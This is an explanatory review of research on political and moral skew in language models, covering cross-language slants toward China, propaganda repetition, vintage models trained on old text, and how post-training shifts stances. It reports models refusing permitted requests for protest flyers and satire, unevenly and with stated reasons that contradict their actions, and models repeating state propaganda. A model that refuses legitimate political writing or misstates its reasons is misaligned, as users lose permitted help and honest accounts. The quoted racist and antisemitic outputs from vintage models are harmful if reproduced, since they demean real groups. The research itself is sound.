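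DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favorable to China than its English answer 59% of the time. This gap was small only because its English answers were already strongly favorable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares the models with each other in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both Chinese and English.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models completed more of the state-coordinated phrases. Some of the increase may come from a change in method. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write four times as much, so there was more text in which to find a match.

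*Cross-National Audit* reports that the relationship with press freedom also persisted in a rerun that dropped every question a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the results for different models are based on different sets of questions.

The reruns are good evidence that the pattern persists in newer models, but they add little about its cause. The researchers have done the training experiment only on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

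### Requests to criticize leaders

Models can also favor a government by refusing to help its critics. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published that July. The Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five allow it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). All requests were in English and came from Australia.

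On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The table shows how much individual models differed.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
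| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals cited local law, as when Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize Thailand's king and mentioned the country's ban on insulting the monarchy. But the law can't fully explain the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, and only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The models' stated reasons are also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it could not make a protest flyer about any political leader, yet it always made one about Donald Trump or King Charles when asked.

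A model that refuses to write a flyer against a leader won't necessarily praise that leader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, but when the researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions on China's leaders and institutions, only one of its 31 usable answers was favorable. All 60 of DeepSeek V3.2's usable answers were favorable. An answer that seems to favor the government can also be ambiguous. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, so much of that advice may be about the user's safety rather than support for the government.

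The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the refusals. It suggests that models may have absorbed some weak associations from training text, and that later training accounts for the more consistent behavior. The study also tested models directly, without a finished chatbot's search tools and added instructions.

### False news stories from Russia, China and Iran

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) covers six finished chatbots with web access, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote two questions in English, a neutral one and a leading one that assumed the story was true.

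The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Every chatbot corrected a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR used a fairly strict standard, under which an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots were less likely than ordinary search results to leave a story entirely unchallenged, but the AI summaries that some search engines show above their results were more likely to do so.

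Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false claims that favored China. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Eight of the 11 did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. With only ten claims, one or two could account for much of the difference.

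### How the results fit together

The results are more consistent than they seem. NPR found that chatbots debunked about three quarters of false stories in English, which is close to Lin and Blachez's finding that they repeated false claims 24% of the time in English. Waight and colleagues instead compared how favorable answers were between languages. A chatbot can therefore reject most propaganda in English and still describe China's government more favorably in Chinese.

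Live search also makes NPR's test very different from the *Nature* studies. The false stories were at most a few months old, so the chatbots probably had to learn of them from the web rather than from training. Search helps when reliable reports are easy to find, but it can bring state media directly into the answer when such reports are scarce. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Lin and Blachez also found that chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan more often than false claims about the West (35% against 20%), and suggest that the international press covers Taiwan's local news too thinly. An article in Lawfare similarly warns that a handful of unreliable sources can shape answers on little-covered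 topics.

Questions that depend partly on definitions, such as whether China is a democracy, leave more room for official language than factual questions, such as whether Ukraine shelled a monastery, which fact-checkers may already have answered. Lin and Blachez searched the answers for stock phrases such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" and found them in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones.

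Post-training could explain why a model can debunk propaganda but refuse to criticize the government behind it. A developer may train a model to correct false assumptions and also to avoid political material that could put someone in danger. The first would help the model in NPR's test, and the second could produce the refusals the Oversight Board found. Neither would necessarily remove a slant the model learned earlier. In the Llama 2 experiment, the slant remained after post-training in English, although that training was not designed to remove it.

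Researchers could separate these explanations by asking one chatbot the same questions in Chinese and English, with search on and off. If the Chinese answers were more favorable only with search on, the cause would be the pages the chatbot found. A difference that remained with search off would have to come from the model's training.

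## Models trained only on text from the past

Waight and colleagues changed Llama 2's answers by adding Chinese news to its pretraining. Developers of vintage models go further and train only on text published before a chosen year. The training method is much the same as for any other language model, so the main difference is who wrote the text and when. Vintage models are therefore a strong test of the claim that a model's answers reflect its training text. If a model trained on nothing written after 1930 approved of same-sex relationships and married women's careers, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

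### Building a model and checking its cutoff

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, one of the largest vintage models. It has 13 billion parameters, and its training data consists of 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings. The data stops at the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

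All of this text came from paper, so software had to read the scanned pages. For the same amount of computing, a model learns only 30% as much from conventional software's error-filled output as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer AI-based software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

Modern text also leaks into the training data when catalogues give documents the wrong date or old books include later introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

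In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced some leaks of later text to their probable sources. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions, but the model still generated the answer that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The probable cause was that catalogues may date a whole series by its first volume. A series of mining reports that began in 1882 and a congressional journal that began in 1789 had both brought volumes from after 1913 into the training data.

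To check a cutoff, researchers measure how badly the model predicts descriptions of events from different years:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte on descriptions of events from Wikipedia's timelines that happened before its training cutoff, and 1.60 on those that happened after it. A byte is roughly one English character, and a higher figure means a worse prediction. Talkie's error also rose for events after 1930, while that of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

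A few leaked volumes would hardly change these averages, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models about individual events. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information that went beyond the question for 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But it did so for only 53% of earlier events, so the 0.9% may understate how much modern text it was trained on. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked events. A moral opinion usually doesn't reveal a modern source the way an anachronistic date does.

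Modern values can also enter when developers turn the base model into a conversation partner. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used preference optimization with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and afterward trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. The judge rated talkie on how well it followed instructions, not on its morals, but Levine and colleagues accept that such feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles.

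Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing answers in their training examples to use only words from a historical source passage, plus common function words such as "the". This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, although Claude still wrote the first 1,000 questions.

### Verdicts on twelve moral questions

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5. They started from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and looked for moral questions that would make sense to people both in 1930 and today. They chose 12, on these subjects:

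- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception and abortion
- premarital sex, same-sex relations, and employing an openly homosexual teacher
- interracial marriage
- the death penalty and euthanasia
- spanking children
- police permits for buying guns

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary. The model completed it with a one-word verdict, then gave a reason in at most twelve words. For each sentence, the researchers drew 25 random answers and one greedy answer, read them, and picked one to represent the model. They required the reason to be coherent and not circular, and they favored the side the model took most often. They did not edit the answers.

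Talkie's chosen answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On spanking, it was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". But Talkie gave answers both for and against spanking, and did the same for euthanasia, so a single answer to either question misrepresents the model.

The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. This is good evidence that talkie doesn't share a modern assistant's morals, but the proportion would probably be lower for moral questions in general. Four of the questions came from the General Social Survey, where the researchers looked for candidates on which American opinion had changed most. They also made GPT-5.5 take a side by restricting it to two options, because it had commented on the question instead in 94 of 300 early attempts.

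The evidence that talkie's verdicts match real opinion in 1930 is much weaker. No polls from before the cutoff exist, so Yakura and colleagues used the oldest poll available for each of the eight Gallup questions, and some of those polls date from the 1960s. Talkie's verdicts matched the majority view on five of the eight questions, while coin tosses would match four on average. One of the three mismatches was on abortion, where the poll asked about a specific case. The paper also leaves unclear whether Claude's feedback could have affected the verdicts, because it describes the version of talkie used as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another.

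The researchers then had 240 people in the United States and Britain each talk to one of the two models and predict four of its answers. Participants had up to three attempts at each answer, with feedback. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 5, where a 5 required predicting the model's side and essentially its reason. Participants' best attempts averaged 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5, so people could anticipate the older views almost as well as the modern ones. However, repeated attempts made high scores easier, and the researchers had favored answers that people could guess. In open conversation, participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general but contradicted this when it judged particular groups.

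### Prejudice with and without a leading prompt

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, also looked at what a vintage model writes when the prompt doesn't raise a contested subject, as the questions behind the verdicts above did. The paper trained three small models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918. The models only continue text, and they clearly lack information about later events. When prompted for the year the Berlin Wall fell, the largest gave 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

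Kocur prompted two of the models with a loaded phrase from the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". The model with 107 million parameters described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock antisemitic figure of the time. The largest model, with 349 million, imitated a demographic study and invented the statistics. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in one province and, three lines away, gave that province a total of 82,000. When given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the same model wrote an ordinary birth notice.

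To find out how often prejudice appears unprompted, Kocur collected 2,577 of the largest model's continuations of neutral passages that named no national, ethnic or religious group. Of these continuations, 320 (12.4%) named such a group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 in random order and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If that share held for the rest, about 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the top of the plausible range is seven times the bottom. Five modern language models that judged a similar set disagreed about what counted as prejudiced, with the highest rate 6.3 times the lowest.

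The loaded prompt shows that the model learned the antisemitic writing of its period, while the neutral prompts suggest that most of what it writes isn't about such groups. Quoting only the first result would misrepresent the model, and probably Polish newspapers too.

Other vintage models reflect the outlook of their sources. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), a model trained on 19th-century London text associated "progress" with "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while a modern model associated it with "improvement" and "machine". *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a Classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

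### Modern models asked to speak for the past

Asking a modern model to answer as someone from 1910 would be cheaper than training one from scratch, but one obstacle is that current models read present-day attitudes into old text. *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful vocabulary over time, reports that they tend to treat words that are offensive only today as if they had always been derogatory.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used another model to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the 21st century, and giving it 20 period examples instead of one didn't help. The estimates for text from GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, were close to those for the real books, though the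 text was less coherent.

Fine-tuning worked better. After about 2,000 period examples, the smaller GPT-4o-mini produced text whose estimated dates matched those of real books as well as GPT-1914's did. The researchers then fine-tuned it on answers about subjects that people now see differently, including places outside Europe, which writers of the time often described in racial generalizations. Experts who tried to pick the real passage from four answers to each question chose it 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the unmodified GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but experts could still sometimes tell the imitation from the real passage, since otherwise they would have chosen both equally often.

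Newer models do better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies whose answer the model should give. One asks how the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have judged, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu credited Indians, whereas a colonial government report of 1882 had credited Macaulay.

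The table shows some of the results when models wrote their own answers. Passage writing covers questions like the one about Macaulay. The style score measures how closely the writing resembles human prose of the period, from 0 to 100, and real period answers average about 90.

| Model | Passage writing | Knowledge and inference | Apparent date, years too late | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
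| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

With prompting alone, a leading model can now write text that appears to date from within a few years of the intended date, which GPT-4o could not do. The attitudes in the text are less convincing. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day norms, so that female characters become excessively pious and ordinary Victorians say "thee" and "thou". These exaggerations still reflect a present-day view of the past. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 greatly improved its style, but improved its passages much less and slightly reduced its knowledge score.

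Neither study scores moral attitudes separately, so it is unknown how much present-day morality remains after prompting or fine-tuning. A more direct test would be to tell GPT-5.5 to answer Yakura and colleagues' 12 questions as an American of 1930 and compare its answers with talkie's.

### Whose past the models learned

Talkie seems to have learned more about its period than its low score for passage writing suggests. Underwood and colleagues also tested models without requiring them to write, by measuring the probability they gave to real period answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model did best of the seven models tested this way. It gave the real answer the highest probability on 24.9% of the passage-writing questions, compared with 13.6% for a "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues had built with the same architecture and amount of computing but trained on web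 text. This is the clearest evidence here that the training text affects the answers, although it concerns how well they fit the period rather than moral verdicts.

The text these models were trained on came from people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. Yakura and colleagues therefore describe a vintage model as an extension of the surviving written record rather than a sample of what people in 1930 believed. Collection narrows the record further. Nearly four fifths of Kocur's Polish text came from one digital library, and Luo and colleagues' sources are almost all American and British. Any of these models would learn a farm laborer's views on spanking mainly from what other people wrote.

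A cutoff also sets only the latest date of the training text. Talkie's text covers at least a century, so its answer about contraception may reflect text from the 1880s more than text from 1930. That could explain why some of its answers don't match the polls, but the polls were also taken later, which could explain it too.

Differences in size and post-training, as well as in training text, could explain why talkie and GPT-5.5 disagree. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing talkie with its modern twin, which is a closer match. If the two base models disagreed on most of the 12 questions, the training text would be the likely cause. If the twin mostly agreed with talkie, GPT-5.5's verdicts would probably be due more to its post-training.

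## What post-training does to the skew

Comparing base models with tuned ones should show what post-training adds. Santurkar and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, putting their American poll questions to four base models and five tuned ones from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans.

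The table shows opinion alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match, for one base model and one tuned model from each company.

| Model | Very conservative | Liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| AI21 j1-grande (base) | 0.805 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
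| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's tuned model matched all four groups worse than the base model did. Its score fell about twice as far with very conservative people as with liberals, so it ended up relatively closer to liberals, mainly because it moved further from the other groups. Part of the fall comes from how little its answers varied. It usually gave one option a probability above 0.99, and its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%, although Democrats disagree about Biden. When the researchers compared it with each group's most common answers instead of the full spread, it matched liberals and moderates well.

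AI21's tuned model moved in the same direction, but so little that Santurkar and colleagues describe it as behaving like a base model. The size of the shift therefore varies between models. The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the young, degree-holding contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers. But OpenAI has not published who rated its later products, and the researchers decline to conclude that the raters' views caused the shift. They also found exceptions by topic, such as religion, where even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

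### What a base model's answer is worth

These comparisons assume that the base model answered the questions meaningfully, but it often doesn't. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, an October 2026 paper, reports that three newer base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of poll questions, whatever the topic. The paper therefore does not treat those answers as preferences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found much the same in older base models, whose answer probabilities evened out once the order of the options was varied.

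Random answers score fairly well with any divided population. If a base model answers at random, its score could fall after post-training simply because its answers now depend on the question, and it would seem to have moved away from the public. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, but a model whose answers don't depend on the question could pass that check.

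*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) shows that a model can match people's moral judgments much better than its direct answers suggest. The researchers asked four open models to mark 2,024 everyday moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice," true or false. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance, and the chat version did about 8 percentage points better. The researchers then used an algorithm that searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the base model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. Without any human labels, this method matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time for every model, which was better than the chat versions did.

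The base models had evidently learned much about ordinary moral judgment that didn't appear in their direct answers. A difference between a base model and an assistant can therefore be a change in values, a gain in the ability to answer, or both. Researchers can better separate the two by following a model through post-training or by controlling what it learns there.

### Where the stance comes from

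Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of models at regular points during post-training and asked each copy the same 550 open questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The questions cover 11 topics and come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. Each copy wrote five answers per question, and GPT-4o rated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 ratings and agreed with 92% of them.

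They define a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities for these three stances. Drift is the change in one of them between two copies:

drift = probability of the stance in the later copy − probability in the earlier copy

For example, if a model is neutral on immigration 40% of the time before a training stage and 78% afterward, its drift towards neutrality is 0.38.

They found this drift when they put Llama 3 3B through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. The neutral share came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality rose by just 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15.

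The difference reflects what was in the two datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and in a sample of these, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach opinions about immigration. Older OpenAI models wrote the answers in both, so the new models picked up their refusals from WildChat and their agreeableness from Alpaca.

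"Support" can be a misleading measure of political slant. Several topics have names that put supporters on the progressive side, including "climate change action" and "gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights". A model that had only learned to agree would look progressive on those topics. It would also appear to favor the death penalty, another of the 11 topics.

The finding that SFT accounts for most of post-training's effect on the skew fits Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' comparison of the Olmo models, where most of the change in the countries mentioned in answers also happened during SFT.

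### When preference training changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their models on two standard sets of preference data, each with about 61,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that largely stops adjusting the model once the better answer is ahead by a set margin. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. That description fits abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11, better than action on climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. On the three topics they tabulate, every method made the model less neutral.

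Still, the changes were mostly smaller than those from SFT, probably because the better and worse answers in a pair usually took a similar stance and differed in length, tone or style. For example, when a rater picks the clearer of two answers that both favor abortion rights, the choice trains the model to be clearer, not to change its stance.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset in which the stances did differ. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer for a position and one against it. The supportive answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how far each method moved a Llama 3 3B model, already fine-tuned on WildChat, towards the preferred stance.

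| Method | Immigration: support preferred | Immigration: opposition preferred | Abortion: support preferred | Abortion: opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

When the preferred and rejected answers clearly differed in stance, DPO could make a mostly neutral model's answers support either side. PPO hardly changed the model's stance. PPO penalizes moving away from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty led to more drift.

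Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards but moves the model only partway towards a stance it doesn't lean towards. The immigration results fit this, but on abortion DPO moved the model slightly further towards opposition than towards support. Some of DPO's greater effect may come from its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment and was 20 times higher than for PPO or SimPO. The researchers took these settings from common practice, so the table shows what developers might typically get.

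### Two groups' answers in eleven proportions

Bhatia and colleagues compared datasets that leaned in different ways, while *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* controls exactly how far the data lean. It uses American poll questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The three pairs of groups are Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

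Each pair had 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Half the questions went into training, each in 25 new wordings. The other half tested whether a lean would spread to questions the training had not covered.

The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways. One used SFT alone, and the others added DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question, here eight, and training reinforces those that score above their average. Every stage before the last used an even mix, unless the researchers were testing something else.

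The agreement score is the share of the model's answers that side with the first group, leaving out answers that match neither:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's most common answer. The amplification score compares this with p, the first group's share of the training data. It is

agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

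Suppose Democrats' answers make up 70% of the data and the model's answers then match theirs on 85% of the questions. Its agreement is 0.85 and amplification is 0.15, or 15 points. A model that reproduced the mix would have an amplification of 0.

The table gives the average amplification, in points, for each path, calculated from the published scores for the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25 points, because a set that is already 90% one-sided can become only slightly more so.

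| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models' answers were more one-sided than the data in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. The exception was Qwen3 on the education questions, after GRPO and then DPO.

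Some of this amplification comes from recording only the model's most probable answer. If a model learned that Democrats' answers were right 70% of the time and Republicans' 30%, its most probable answer would be the Democratic one every time. When the researchers scored the full probabilities, amplification was lower on every path, especially after SFT alone, but it did not disappear. The ranking of the paths can also change under that measure, so the differences between paths in the table are less certain than the amplification itself. The most probable answer still matters in practice because it is the one users are most likely to see.

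On uncovered questions, the models leaned towards the group with more of the training data, but less than the data did, which is why the figures are negative. Their answers shifted as a group's share of the data rose from 30% to 70% and changed little outside that range. A developer who trains a model on lopsided answers about gun control could therefore expect its answers about immigration to shift somewhat, but much less than its answers about gun control.

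Training the models to reason before answering removed most of the amplification on covered questions. How often the models agreed with a party then matched that party's share of the training answers almost exactly, so a model trained on 70% Democratic answers sided with Democrats about 70% of the time.

### Which training can undo a lean

The same researchers then tried to rebalance skewed models. They started with 11 versions of each model, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and trained each version further on every mix.

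A second round of SFT brought every model back to the middle, always with a mix that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had started. Bringing a strongly Republican model back to the middle with DPO took data with a clear Democratic majority.

Combining DPO and GRPO was the least reliable approach. When DPO came first, 17 of the 33 starting models could not be balanced with any mix in the final stage, compared with 10 when GRPO came first.

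DPO followed by GRPO also had the lowest amplification in the table, and the same mechanism could explain both results. DPO makes a model very confident, so its eight attempts at a question tend to be the same. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce when they all match. The researchers suggest this may explain the low amplification. If so, GRPO barely moves the model from where DPO left it, whether or not that was the middle. Low amplification on this path is therefore not evidence that the method is fair.

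These experiments used small models and trained them almost entirely on opinions, whereas a commercial developer would mix such examples with much other material. But amplification persisted when the researchers added general tasks and when they started from models that had already had post-training. The measure also exaggerates the distance between groups, since 51% of one group and 49% of the other may have given the same answer.

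#### Leans that pass from model to model

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a practice called distillation. To test whether this transfers a political or religious lean, researchers had models with such a lean answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers, which contained no opinions.

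The teachers' lean passed to their students, but only faintly. Teachers that leaned in opposite directions were on average 62.8 points apart in agreement on the covered questions, while their students were between 1.5 and 5.6 points apart, depending on the student model. The direction was consistent across the tests, including mathematics, where the answers were written solutions rather than option numbers.

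If DeepSeek trained on GPT models' output, as has been alleged, answers about mathematics alone would probably have passed on little of OpenAI's outlook. WildChat and Alpaca suggest that answers about divorce or immigration would have passed it on more directly.

### What reward models bring from pretraining

The reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback is itself a language model, retrained to score answers, so it could introduce values of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma.

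Researchers asked each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer. Some of them had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

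The new study found the same pattern across 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The ten top-scoring answers from the Gemma group included on average five words about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama group. When the study classified words using a dictionary of moral terms, the Llama group ranked fairness and authority higher and the Gemma group ranked care, loyalty and purity higher, although these results were less consistent when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

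The base models already differed, giving different probabilities to the same words. To see whether preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Bringing Llama and Gemma close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both still differed from a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The two standard datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used had only about 61,000 comparisons each.

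A base model's values can therefore reach the finished assistant by two routes. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model produces

P(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(β × reward) / Z

P₀ is the probability in the starting model, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to write "freedom" as "love", and β is 1. If both words earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 4 to 1. To make them equally likely, "love" would need a reward about 1.39 (ln 4) higher. If the reward model comes from the same family as the starting model and scores "freedom" 0.5 higher, the ratio rises to about 6.6 to 1, even if the raters had no preference between the two words.

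Christian and colleagues showed that the reward models' scores for one-word answers differ, but they did not train assistants with these models to see how the assistants' moral answers changed. One-word answers are also very different from advice about a marriage or an account of a war, so the effect on what users read is still an inference.

### Bias that remains when the answers look fair

Post-training can also change what a model says about a group without changing what it associates with that group. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard bias tests but did show bias on an adapted version of the Implicit Association Test. Psychologists use the original test to detect associations that people won't or can't report, such as a tendency to connect one race with unpleasant words.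 The adapted version looks at which words the model pairs with which group instead of asking for its opinion.

A word-pairing result is hard to interpret alone, because a model might link women with nursing since most nurses are women, and still treat a male and a female applicant alike. Bai and colleagues therefore also measured models' decisions. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Bai and colleagues' association test predicted those decisions. The paper also cites work suggesting that training against openly biased statements may leave the associations in place.

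The problem extends beyond GPT-4, which is now an old model. In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) attribute models' strong results on tests of explicit bias to developers' guardrails, and report that research on reducing implicit bias is still limited. A developer can easily train a model on the sentence "All ethnic groups are equally trustworthy," but it is harder to find and change whatever makes the model choose one surname over another in a list of job applicants.

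### When a skew shrinks and when it grows

Ordinary post-training reduces a skew when its examples cover the relevant questions and are more balanced than what the base model learned. The benefit can be small. Alizadeh and colleagues also showed models 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "women have the right to equal pay", with 213 identities in place of "women". Base models wrongly rejected 11.97% of the statements, and chat models rejected 9.85%. Some of these errors may not be prejudice. A model could reject the statement about equal pay because women in many places are not paid equally. The error rates fell sharply when the statements used "should have" instead of "have".

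Post-training increases a skew when one group's answers dominate the training examples and users see only the most probable reply. This can happen unintentionally, as when a company hires raters who mostly share one outlook or trains on answers from a model that is already skewed.

Whether a change reduces the skew also depends on what the skew is measured against. The model trained on WildChat became more neutral about immigration, which moved it closer to OpenAI's norm of not taking sides but probably further from the views of most populations.

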